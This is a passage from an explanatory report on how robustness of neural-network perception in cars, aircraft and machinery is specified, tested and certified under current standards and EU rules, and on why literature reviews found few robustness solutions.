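Engineers can reduce this risk by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A slightly raised novelty score might make the car slow down and leave a larger gap, which does little harm if the alarm is false. A persistently high score might make it leave the road at the next exit. A separate radar function could continue to brake for large objects throughout. These measures work when fog thickens over several minutes, but if a low sun blinds the camera as the car comes over a hill, the car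 may reach a deer before any of them takes effect. For such sudden changes, the detector has to be robust, or the car has to approach the hill slowly enough to stop.

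## What evidence of robustness do standards and certifiers ask for?

Engineers who have written requirements, tested a detector and added a monitor still have to convince an outside body, such as an aviation authority, a vehicle regulator or a certification firm, that the system is safe enough. Most of the standards and laws for learned components were new or unfinished in December 2026. They generally call for robustness checks, and several name kinds of test, but they almost always let the company seeking approval set the permitted error rate.

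### Why ISO 26262 fits a trained network badly

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Its definition of "robust design" is almost the same as the IEEE definition of robustness. The difficulty is with the evidence it recommends for software. Engineers trace each safety requirement to the design and then to the code, colleagues inspect the code, and testers measure structural coverage, the share of the program that their tests run.

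Structural coverage works well for handwritten rules. Suppose a program is meant to brake if the radar reports an object and the car is moving faster than 10 km/h. At the strictest level, D, the standard highly recommends showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one true. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the last two tests will fail.

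A network has no such rules to test, and processing a single photograph will usually run every line of its program. Testers could therefore reach full coverage with one image without learning whether the detector finds a deer in fog. Counting hidden units instead of lines of code doesn't help much. Two images could in principle switch each of 300 units both on and off, but those units have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns.

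A detector may miss a deer in fog even when no part is broken and the code has no mistakes. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it is unclear whether the standard covers such a miss.

Aviation has the same problem. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that current certification relies on designs that people make for other people to understand, and on code that can be traced to functional requirements. Nobody can trace a network's weights to such requirements.

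### Later standards for cars and for neural networks

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault. It calls a weakness such as poor detection in glare a "functional insufficiency", and it calls a condition that exposes the weakness, such as low sun, a "triggering condition". The glare and dust in NHTSA's Tesla investigation would count as triggering conditions. Engineers search for these conditions, reduce the risk from those they find, and gather evidence that few dangerous ones remain unknown. The standard does not supply a maximum accident rate, so the maker has to set that or another acceptance criterion and work out how much testing would show that the system meets it.

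ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers how to derive safety requirements for a learned component, choose and check the data, and build an argument that the component is safe. Engineers consider robustness among other properties, but they choose the tests and limits themselves.

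ISO/IEC 24029 is about the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No detector could meet this definition literally, since thick enough fog hides the deer. The report sorts assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, the mathematical proofs described earlier. The user decides how large a disturbance the proof covers, so a company could follow part 2 exactly and prove only that its detector tolerates changes of one brightness level.

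### What Europe's aviation regulator wants applicants to test

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more specific guidance in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). The paper describes what the agency expects from applicants, the companies that seek approval, but it is not law. It sets numbered objectives and adds "anticipated" means of compliance, EASA's early view of how to meet each one.

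EASA splits the work on robustness into two tasks. For stability, the applicant checks how the network's output responds to expected fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise, throughout the operating conditions. For robustness in adverse conditions, the applicant tests difficult cases, such as snow and fog for computer vision. These tests should also include inputs from outside the operating conditions and "adversarial" cases, by which EASA means cases that don't follow from the requirements but may affect the component's behaviour.

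The applicant must do both tasks twice, once on the trained network and once on the version that will run on the aircraft's equipment. Other objectives require the applicant to assess differences between the computers that run the two versions. These checks address Szász and colleagues' concern that a network may behave differently on other hardware. The applicant must also analyse how training responds to changes in the data or the random starting weights, which caused the large differences Le and Cao found between otherwise identical networks.

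The guidance also asks applicants to evaluate performance across all pairs of the parameters that describe the operating conditions. Suppose there are five parameters, such as light, rain, visibility, speed and lens condition, with four levels each. Testing every combination would take 1,024 set-ups, but 16 well-chosen ones cover every pair of levels for any two parameters. Those 16 include only a quarter of the 64 possible combinations for any three parameters, so a detector that fails only when the road is wet, the sun is low and the lens is dirty could easily pass.

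None of the robustness objectives sets a pass mark. Applicants must link the network's measured performance to the safety assessment, much as Pai derived the permitted miss rate for the no-entry sign detector. EASA calls formal methods promising but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations like those described earlier. It suggests using them to find inputs that cause the network to make errors and adding those inputs to the training data.

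EASA makes up for these gaps by restricting where applicants may use networks. Aviation components are graded by how serious their failure could be, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety. Under the 2024 guidance, EASA would initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only at level C or below in aircraft, because it did not yet have means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at higher levels. For networks trained without labels, the limit was level D. These limits exclude any network whose errors could destroy the aircraft, but would probably allow Pai's sign detector, whose loss the safety assessment rated as minor.

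The guidance also rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a learned component. This would make SMILE's plan harder to apply in aviation, because the plan gave the network a lenient requirement and its safety cage the strict one.

### From guidance to rules

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

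On 3 June 2026, EASA also published a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present. In a status paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still listed both documents as proposals. The status paper gives authorities questions to ask applicants, including whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how the applicant verified robustness, but no figure for judging the answers.

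To find better methods, EASA managed a two-year research project called MLEAP, carried out by Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project's aim, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement of the final report, was to identify concrete means of compliance. Robustness was one of its main topics, and in Issue 02 of the concept paper EASA expected the results to refine the robustness tests.

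Since 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International have been working on a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would cover the learned components that existing aviation software standards fit poorly. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft in December, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Documents with supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

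The standard's first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled data and stop learning before use. It will leave information security to other work, which may put deliberate attacks largely outside its scope. The August 2025 draft set C as the highest permitted level in aircraft, the same limit as in EASA's guidance. But for air traffic control, it allowed software at level 2 of the relevant scale, which EASA's 2024 guidance excluded. EASA could therefore reject a system that follows the standard, unless the standard and EASA's guidance have since been aligned.

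SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as a matter of "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Engineers set the requirements at the system level, and a finished network is either correct and qualified or neither. Under this approach, a sign detector that misses up to 10% of images could count as correct if its requirements allowed that rate, so the requirements would determine how strict the evidence of robustness is.

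### What EU law adds

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of robustness throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article mentions backup systems as one way to achieve this and requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but specifies no test or threshold itself.

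The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Under the original timetable, as the European Commission described it in 2025, most rules for high-risk systems would apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the type. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late.

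Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. Instead, the Act obliges the Commission to take its requirements into account when it adopts new rules under those laws. EASA's 2025 proposal is the first step towards this in aviation.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires the control systems of industrial machines to withstand both the stresses of their intended operation and outside influences, including foreseeable attacks. This requirement is close to the IEEE definition of robustness, although the Regulation does not call it that. The Regulation also requires an independent assessment of certain machines that use machine learning for safety functions, but does not specify how the assessor should measure a network's robustness.

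| Document | Status in December 2026 | Meaning of robustness | Method | Error limit for a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition published in 2018 | Defines "robust design" | Code inspection, structural coverage and other tests | None; its numerical targets concern hardware |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | No definition; uses "triggering conditions" | Kinds of analysis and testing | Maker decides |
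| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | One of several safety-related properties | Maker decides | Maker decides |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Part 1 published in 2021, part 2 in 2023 | Maintaining performance "under any circumstances" | Statistical, formal and empirical methods | User decides |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02 published in March 2024; Issue 03 proposed in June 2026 | Stability, and performance in adverse conditions | Kinds of test case | Applicant derives it from the safety assessment |
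| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Final text unpublished | Final text unpublished | Draft leaves it to system requirements |
| AI Act, Article 15 | In force; high-risk rules originally due in August 2026 and 2027, postponement proposed | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Mentions backup systems but no test | None |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No definition; systems must withstand stresses and outside influences | Independent assessment for some machines | None |

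### The certificate for Oxa's driverless tractor

In December 2026, the German certification firm TÜV SÜD certified a terminal tractor that uses machine learning in a safety function. The tractor tows trailers around ports and logistics yards and has a driving system from the British company Oxa. Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, reported that TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor's obstacle detection, collision avoidance and cybersecurity under the Machinery Regulation. TÜV SÜD describes the tractor as the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

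Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor's safety architecture, including its use of AI and its protection against system corruption. Oxa takes legal responsibility for the complete vehicle, so it can't treat the driving software as a separate part supplied by another company.

Neither report gives a miss rate, a false-alarm rate, the number of tests, or the weather and light in which the tractor may operate. TÜV SÜD may well have examined such figures, and certifiers often keep a client's test data confidential. But a port operator who reads only these reports cannot tell whether the tractor would detect a worker in fog, or how it would respond if it could not. The reports also don't indicate whether the assessment covered dust and glare, which are likely to matter more than fog in Dubai, where the first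 tractors are going.

The certificate applies to a specified vehicle configuration, and operators remain responsible for assessing the risks at their own sites. Oxa's platform includes tools for checking new software before release. The two articles do not cover how much of the assessment TÜV SÜD would repeat if Oxa retrained the detector, although this matters to buyers.

Paul Newman, Oxa's founder and chief executive, told Browning that from January 2027, machinery that relies on machine learning for safety "can no longer be self-declared" by its maker. An authorised independent body will have to assess it before it can carry the CE mark required for sale in the EU. The Regulation refers more narrowly to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A maker might argue that a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory is not self-evolving,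 so the rule does not cover it.

### Earlier approvals of driverless tractors

Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (July 2025) reported on a tractor that the German company Fernride was preparing to run without a driver at a port near Tallinn. TÜV SÜD had already assessed several other driverless tractors under older rules or its own scheme. Fernride's certificate covered the safety concept and system design. TÜV SÜD described its work as an assessment of the safety and cybersecurity concept in preparation for further steps towards CE conformity. Such an assessment can show that engineers have identified the hazards and planned a response to each, but it does not by itself show how often a detector fails.

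The American company Outrider received a certificate the following month under TÜV SÜD's "AV Conformity Framework". According to *Outrider safety system for self-driving terminal tractors passes TÜV SÜD assessment* (Osborne, 2025), the safety system has 14 mechanisms for responding to more than 200,000 hazards and can detect anomalies in the vehicle's surroundings. The hazard count indicates how thorough the analysis was, but it is not a count of tests and cannot be converted into a failure rate.

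EVMagz reports that TÜV SÜD also approved a driverless tractor system from Embotech for gated industrial sites. That certificate covered functional safety, electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility and cybersecurity.

If Oxa's tractor is TÜV SÜD's first machine with AI in a safety function, TÜV SÜD presumably did not think AI had that role in the machines it approved earlier. A vehicle can use a network to recognise trailers and plan its movements while conventional sensors and fixed rules prevent collisions, much as in a safety cage. The certifier can then judge the conventional part by familiar methods. Those approvals are therefore weak evidence that certifiers had found a way to assess a network's robustness.

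### Should a standard set the number?

Levy and Perl want public authorities to set the permitted failure rate. One reason to agree is that companies can otherwise choose tests that suit their products. Suppose one maker reports that its detector finds 99.5% of animals in fog, and another reports 98%. If the first tested at a visibility of 200 metres and the second at 100 metres, the second detector may well be better. Both makers would have tested an adverse condition, as EASA's guidance suggests, but a buyer could not compare the results.

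A required method would also give certifiers a firmer basis for rejecting a weak application. When the rules require only an "appropriate" level, a certifier who considers the evidence insufficient has to argue that with the company paying for the assessment.

The opposing view is that nobody yet knows which method should be compulsory. An EASA research document says more work is needed to find efficient and practicable means of compliance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently.

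A premature choice could do harm. If EASA had required proofs of robustness to small brightness changes in 2024, companies would have had an incentive to use certified training, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and would have gained little protection against fog. Standards are also slow to correct. The committee behind ED-324 has been working for seven years, and car makers in 2026 still had to fit their networks to the 2018 edition of ISO 26262.

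A single error limit for all networks would make little sense. Missing 10% of images may be acceptable in Pai's sign detector but disastrous in a system that acts on each image alone. *Lost in Vagueness*, the paper on the AI Act, argues for robustness standards that take context into account.

These objections are much weaker against performance requirements for the whole vehicle. UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, requires a car that uses the function at up to 60 km/h to have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. The system must also detect conditions that shorten this range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down. The rule applies whether or not the car uses a neural network, so better methods of analysing networks would not make it obsolete. A regulator could set similar requirements for stated levels of fog or darkness, but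 would still have to decide how many tests a maker needs to pass.

Regulators could also require companies to publish their test conditions and results before there is an agreed test method. Article 13 of the AI Act partly does this by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect. The provider still chooses the measure, and the article does not apply directly to cars or aircraft. But a buyer who can see that a company tested its detector only in daylight can ask how well it works at dusk.

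## How few explicit solutions are there, and why?

A regulator needs a working method for showing robustness before it can make one compulsory. Borg and colleagues found that researchers and engineers agreed on the importance of robustness but not on how to tackle it. Their literature review also found more solutions for two other challenges than for robustness. Later reviews with broader selection rules found much more work on robustness. In the review with the most detailed categories, however, almost all of that work concerns deliberate attacks, and hardly any concerns rain, fog or worn sensors.

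### Sixty-four papers and a map

Englund and colleagues mention that a master's project at Blekinge Institute of Technology contributed to the literature review. Two students there, Shenjian Gao and Yanwen Tan, co-authored the published paper.

Borg and colleagues found papers for the review by snowballing. They started from 14 varied papers, checked their references and the newer papers that cited them, then repeated this with each new batch. After four rounds they had 64 papers. A paper qualified if it described the engineering of a machine learning system, concerned autonomous machines such as cars or aircraft, and addressed verification, validation or safety analysis.

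Many of the papers were old. Twenty-nine dated from 2002 to 2007 and mostly concerned neural networks in aircraft controllers that adapt during flight. Another 25 dated from 2013 to 2016 and mostly concerned cars.

The researchers tried two existing classification schemes, but neither covered all the papers, so they derived their own categories from what they read. They grouped the challenges into seven categories, which survey respondents later rated, and the solutions into five.

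| Solution category | What it covers | Distinct proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | Mathematical proofs that a specification holds | 8 |
| Control theory | Verifying learning behaviour with techniques from automatic control | 7 |
| Probabilistic methods | Statistics such as uncertainty estimates and confidence intervals | 7 |
| Test case design | Ways to create effective test cases | 5 |
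| Process guidelines | Guidance on tasks such as collecting training data | 4 |

One more proposal, the BRAiVE road trial, went into a category called "other".

Borg and colleagues then linked each solution to the challenge it was meant to address. Transparency had the most links, followed by state-space explosion. Requirements specification and systems engineering had none.

The number of solutions for each challenge did not follow how often the papers raised it. Transparency attracted the most solutions, although the papers raised it only twice. They raised state-space explosion six times, robustness four times, requirements and test specification three times each, systems engineering twice, and adversarial attacks once.

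These numbers are small, and all 21 mentions come from eight of the 64 papers. The four papers that raised robustness include the US Air Force report on unpredictable environments and a Google Brain list of AI safety problems, one of which is robustness to distributional shift. None of the four proposed solutions.

Borg and colleagues published the map only as a diagram in which thicker lines stand for more solutions, and their text gives no number for robustness. Robustness probably had at least one solution, because the text names only two challenges without any. At best, it had the third most, behind transparency and state-space explosion. If each of the 32 proposals, including the road trial, addressed no more than one challenge, robustness had at most nine solutions. Ten would have required at least 11 for state-space explosion and 12 for transparency, a total of at least 33.

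"Few" therefore means somewhere between one and nine solutions in 64 papers, and fewer than for two other challenges.

### What the selection rules left out

Borg and colleagues' selection criteria probably lowered the count. They excluded papers about requirements engineering, software architecture or implementation unless the papers targeted verification, validation or safety analysis. This alone could explain why requirements specification had no solutions. It probably also removed work on robustness. A paper that shows how to train a detector on foggy images is about implementation, so it would not have qualified, even though the engineers building the animal detector would find it useful.

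The map also depends on which problem each paper presented its method as solving. Arnold and Alexander's paper, listed under test case design, describes a way to automatically generate difficult surroundings in which to test a robot's control software. This is very close to testing robustness, which the IEEE defines partly in terms of "stressful environmental conditions". Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues used on the aircraft networks, is listed under formal methods and can check whether a network's answer survives small changes to its input. If a paper presented such a method as a way to cope with a huge number of possible inputs, the map linked it to state-space explosion. The map shows only totals for each pair of categories, so readers can't check where individual papers were placed.

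One of the 14 starting papers describes a "robust safety-oriented" cruise controller. Borg and colleagues included the paper to find approaches based on control theory, but it does not appear in their table of solutions. They may have left it out because it is about building a controller, not verifying one. An engineer who needs a robust vehicle would probably still count the controller as a solution.

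Even the total of 64 is slightly uncertain. Four entries in the published list cite the same work as an earlier entry, and two different papers share a number, so the list may contain only 61 different papers.

The selection rules are the best-supported explanation for the low count because anyone can check them in the paper. However, readers cannot tell from these rules how many solutions a broader search would have found.

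### Seventeen papers on robustness, all about attacks

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018. Sixty-eight of them had appeared since 2016, so SMILE's review, which ended in 2017, missed much of a rapid increase in publications. Zhang and Li found only 27 of the papers by searching databases for terms such as "safety" and "deep learning", and the other 56 by following references. This suggests that many relevant papers do not use the vocabulary of safety engineering.

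Four of the papers discussed only general ideas. Zhang and Li sorted the other 79 into five themes by main contribution.

| Theme | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 31 | Visualising a network's inner layers to help find errors |
| Robustness | 17 | Detecting adversarial examples |
| Safety properties | 13 | Proving that a simplified type of network resists adversarial changes |
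| Resilience to failures | 11 | Combining networks trained on different data |
| Completeness of testing | 7 | Generating driving scenes in different weather |

Interpretability, which is close to what SMILE called transparency, had the most papers in both reviews. But robustness came second in Zhang and Li's review, with 22% of the classified papers.

Zhang and Li define robustness as the ability to cope with erroneous inputs, whether someone created them on purpose or they are "benign but wrong". By this definition, a picture taken through a cracked lens should count as much as an attack. Yet they divide the 17 papers into four groups that all concern adversarial examples. Seven papers study what such examples are like and how much harm they do, six try to detect them, two try to limit their effect and two use them in training. One paper also considers random noise and blur, which a poor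 camera can produce without an attacker.

The table lists some work on natural conditions under other themes. DeepRoad, the metamorphic testing tool that changes the weather in driving scenes, is under completeness of testing. A study on predicting when a robot's controller will fail, so that the robot can decide whether to discard an action, is under resilience to failures. Each paper could have only one theme, so these did not count towards robustness. Moving them would raise the robustness total, but the table would still have no separate heading for robustness to weather and wear.

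Research on attacks can still help with natural conditions, since a method that bounds a network's output for every small change covers accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. But the changes it covers are far smaller than those caused by fog, as the distances calculated for certificates showed. Seventeen papers on adversarial examples are therefore weak evidence that researchers were addressing the challenge the SMILE engineers rated highly.

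### A review in which robustness came first

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviews 217 papers published between January 2015 and September 2020, selected from 13,464 search results. Robustness and verification were the two most popular categories, ahead of uncertainty, explainability, safe reinforcement learning and direct certification.

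Their selection rules favoured robustness more than SMILE's did. They accepted any general technique that could indirectly help to certify a system, and gave techniques that improve robustness as an example. A new way to train a network could therefore qualify without mentioning a safety standard, provided it wasn't tied to a field such as medicine. Robustness probably ranks higher because of both this rule and three more years of research, but the published numbers don't show how much each contributed.

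Tambon and colleagues define robustness as coping with inputs that differ considerably from the training data, including inputs designed to cause an error. They put the recognition of unfamiliar inputs under the category of uncertainty and testing under verification. SMILE's definition of robustness could have included parts of all three categories, so sorting the 217 papers by that definition might have produced a different ranking.

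Only 14 papers, about 6% of the total, were in the direct certification category, which means they proposed a way to certify a complete machine learning system. According to Tambon and colleagues, most of the other approaches could solve only a specific problem in a general setting and did not try to meet all the safety requirements for a particular use.

These reviews show that papers improving or measuring some form of robustness were no longer scarce by 2020. Their numbers cannot establish a trend, because none of the reviews repeats SMILE's map.

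### Does a vague definition hold research back?

In the workshops, robustness often meant only "something you can trust", which is too vague to design a solution for. Solutions may have been scarce because nobody had defined the problem.

But researchers worked on transparency despite its lack of definition. A network's reasoning can be "understandable" to its developer, a certifier or a driver, and each would need a different explanation. Borg and colleagues found more work on transparency than on any other subject, as did Zhang and Li. Robustness, by comparison, has had an IEEE definition since 1990.

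A narrower version of the explanation fits the evidence better. Researchers who study attacks that make small changes to an image have an exact formula for success, so they can compare methods and report progress. No equally simple formula describes real fog, which may be why researchers turned to attacks rather than weather. The four groups of papers in Zhang and Li's review are consistent with this, but no source shows why individual researchers chose their subjects.

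A shared definition would also make existing solutions easier to find. If one team calls its work "generalisation", another "distribution shift" and a third "test coverage", a carmaker that searches for "robustness" will miss all three.

### Limits on computation and data

Robustness would remain hard even with better definitions. Finding a counterexample for a network is NP-complete, and showing through road tests that a detector meets a strict limit would take millions of hours of driving. Zhang and Li reported that solvers scaled poorly to networks of realistic size.

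These limits affect what a solution can achieve, but they don't explain well why researchers have proposed so few. Formal methods have some of the worst limits, yet they were SMILE's largest solution category. Hard problems often attract researchers, who can publish a partial answer that handles slightly larger networks than the last one.

The limits probably influence which problems researchers choose. Tambon and colleagues found that the most common test datasets in the 217 papers they reviewed were MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. They attribute the popularity of MNIST and CIFAR to their small images, which allow quick experiments and networks that need little computation. An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers, while a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608, about 250 times as many.

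Research that starts from a dataset like MNIST is likely to study pixel changes, because researchers can alter the pixels of a handwritten digit to create an adversarial example but can't use the digit to test whether a system recognizes an object beside a road at dusk. Programs can also generate as many adversarial examples as a researcher wants from any set of images, whereas someone has to find and photograph real deer in thick fog. Artificial fog is easier to produce, but then someone has to show that it resembles real fog.

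The evidence for this explanation is moderately good. The choice of test collections is well documented, but Tambon and colleagues give cost as only a probable reason for it. It is an inference that the choice also reduced work on natural conditions.

### What earns recognition

Borg and colleagues compare deep learning research to the Wild West and say there is "more fame in showcasing impressive applications than updating engineering practices". If they are right, a researcher gains more recognition from a detector that sets a record on a standard test than from one that loses less accuracy at dusk. They give no data on careers, funding or citations to support this observation.

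In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) tested their suspicion that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems much faster than they were assessing whether those systems were safe. They examined papers from 2015 to 2020 in 16 conferences and journals on safety, software engineering and machine learning, and found 140 relevant ones.

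Thirty-eight papers applied machine learning in safety-critical systems, and 36 assessed the safety of systems that contain it. Seventy-four used machine learning as a tool for analysing safety, for example to find patterns in accident records. A few papers belonged to more than one group. The researchers were surprised that the first two groups were nearly equal in size. They had expected a larger difference, and concluded that they would have been right before 2020.

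They then looked at two conferences on vehicles and transport. They found no papers in six years of the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium that assessed the safety of a system containing machine learning, and only a couple at the International Conference on Intelligent Transportation Systems.

The comparison is not entirely even because Askarpour and colleagues searched the two transport conferences only for machine learning terms and treated safety as implied. This raised the count of papers that apply the technology, but it would not have hidden papers that assess safety, so the zero is still informative. It suggests that researchers who build driving systems and researchers who assess them publish in different places.

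Askarpour and colleagues counted 19 papers that assessed safety at machine learning conferences and 15 in safety publications. These results suggest that machine learning research does not simply ignore safety, although they say that machine learning and software engineering researchers tend to overlook it. The count covers safety in general, so it does not show how many of these papers dealt with robustness.

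The idea that research rewards discourage work on robustness is therefore mostly conjecture. The zero at the vehicle symposium is consistent with it, but simpler causes could also explain the zero, such as the conference attracting people who build things. Robustness research also has its own rankings. The verification competition awards points for solved tasks, so researchers can earn recognition for proving that a network is robust without working on fog.

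### Proofs for academics, simulators for industry

Borg and colleagues concluded that academics had concentrated on formal methods, control theory and probabilistic methods, while practitioners saw more promise in simulated tests. The counts support the conclusion about academics, since 22 of the 31 classified proposals (71%) fell into those three categories, compared with five in test case design.

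The engineers surveyed liked simulated tests somewhat better than formal methods, but they did not reject formal methods. Both had the same median rating, and the most common rating was 5 for simulated tests and 4 for formal methods.

Later reviews also make it hard to separate industry from academia. Zhang and Li found that 47 of their 83 papers had a company employee among the authors or used a real industrial system. In the review by Tambon and colleagues, 40% of the papers came from companies, alone or with universities. Zhang and Li even call better interpretability crucial from industry's point of view, although SMILE's respondents had rated robustness higher.

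The age of SMILE's papers explains part of the pattern. Many of the papers from 2002 to 2007 concerned flight controllers that keep learning. Such a controller might adjust itself in a way that makes the aircraft unstable, and control theory has long dealt with stability. A car's camera network usually stops learning before the car goes on sale, so methods for keeping a learning controller stable address a problem it does not have. The papers on test case design that Borg and colleagues found all date from after 2012, when research on cars was growing.

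A preference for proofs can explain which kinds of solution researchers proposed, but not why few solutions addressed robustness, since researchers can apply both proofs and simulators to robustness.

### Failure data that companies keep

Carmakers have cameras on the road in every season, so they have recordings of glare, dirt and near misses that no university could collect. If they keep these private, outside researchers have to guess which conditions matter and cannot check whether a remedy works on real failures.

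This is plausible, and it fits the lack of published error rates for Oxa's tractor and the limitations of Tesla's crash data. But none of the literature reviews measured how often a lack of company data stopped a study or changed its subject.

Lack of access to failure data cannot be the only obstacle, since researchers have tested detectors with artificial fog, public collections of bad-weather photographs and simulators. The companies that hold the data also publish research, as the figures on industry involvement show. A carmaker might solve a problem internally and never describe the solution, in which case the shortage would exist only in the published literature. The idea that lack of data limits research remains conjecture until someone tests it, for example by checking whether research on a condition such as low sun increases after a company releases its recordings of it.

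### Are solutions now plentiful?

An engineer reading the literature in 2026 could reasonably object that explicit solutions are no longer scarce. *Testing machine learning based systems* (Riccio, Jahangirova et al., 2020) observed that the spread of machine learning to driving, healthcare and finance had already drawn much attention to its quality assurance. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems* (Perez Cerrolaza et al., 2023) calls the literature on combining AI with safety engineering "vast and fragmented".

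There are also many methods for each stage of the work, from verification tools to monitors for unfamiliar inputs, and AI programming tools have made it easier to produce more of them. On this view, engineers lack evidence that a method that works on a test collection will also make a whole vehicle safer.

Two reviews support this view. Tambon and colleagues found 217 papers, of which only 14 proposed a direct route to certification, and they noted that researchers mostly studied robustness, uncertainty, explainability and verification separately. In Zhang and Li's review, 59 of the 83 papers addressed general uses, 13 addressed cars and five addressed autonomous aircraft. Fifty-one papers tested their methods only in experiments or simulations, and 26 tested them in a real-world setting.

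Combining the methods is harder than their separate results suggest. SMIRK's monitor, for example, rejected a road worker whom the detector had correctly recognised. Artificial snow made a driving network fail most of its runs but barely affected a network that labels road scenes, so a good result for one component may be weak evidence about the whole vehicle.

Some research has moved from networks towards the systems around them. *Evaluating Artificial Neural Network Robustness for Safety-Critical Systems*, a thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, begins with Zhang and Li's review. It also includes a 2021 paper on how network robustness affects the safety of autonomous vehicles, and a 2023 survey of ways to evaluate classifier robustness in operation. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) covers what engineers do after a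 driving system fails. It describes the field as "fragmented yet promising" and suggests standards for defining problems and terms. Such standards would also help engineers compare methods for robustness.

The objection is convincing for the literature as a whole but less so for natural conditions, because many of the methods for fog, dusk and sensor damage measure the loss of performance without reducing it. A corruption benchmark can show that a detector loses half its score in fog, but engineers then have to find a remedy. The usual remedy is further training, and its results vary. It helped the simulated driving network considerably in fog but did not help the drone detectors with real night photographs.

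The remaining shortage is easier to see if only complete solutions count. Suppose a carmaker must meet the example fog requirement for the animal detector, which permits 1 miss in 200 encounters. A complete solution would need a way to build such a detector, a test in fog of the required density, and evidence that the car brakes in time when the detector works. Researchers have published methods for each part. A paper that covers only one might count as a solution in a literature review, but the carmaker would still have to develop the other two and show that all three work together.
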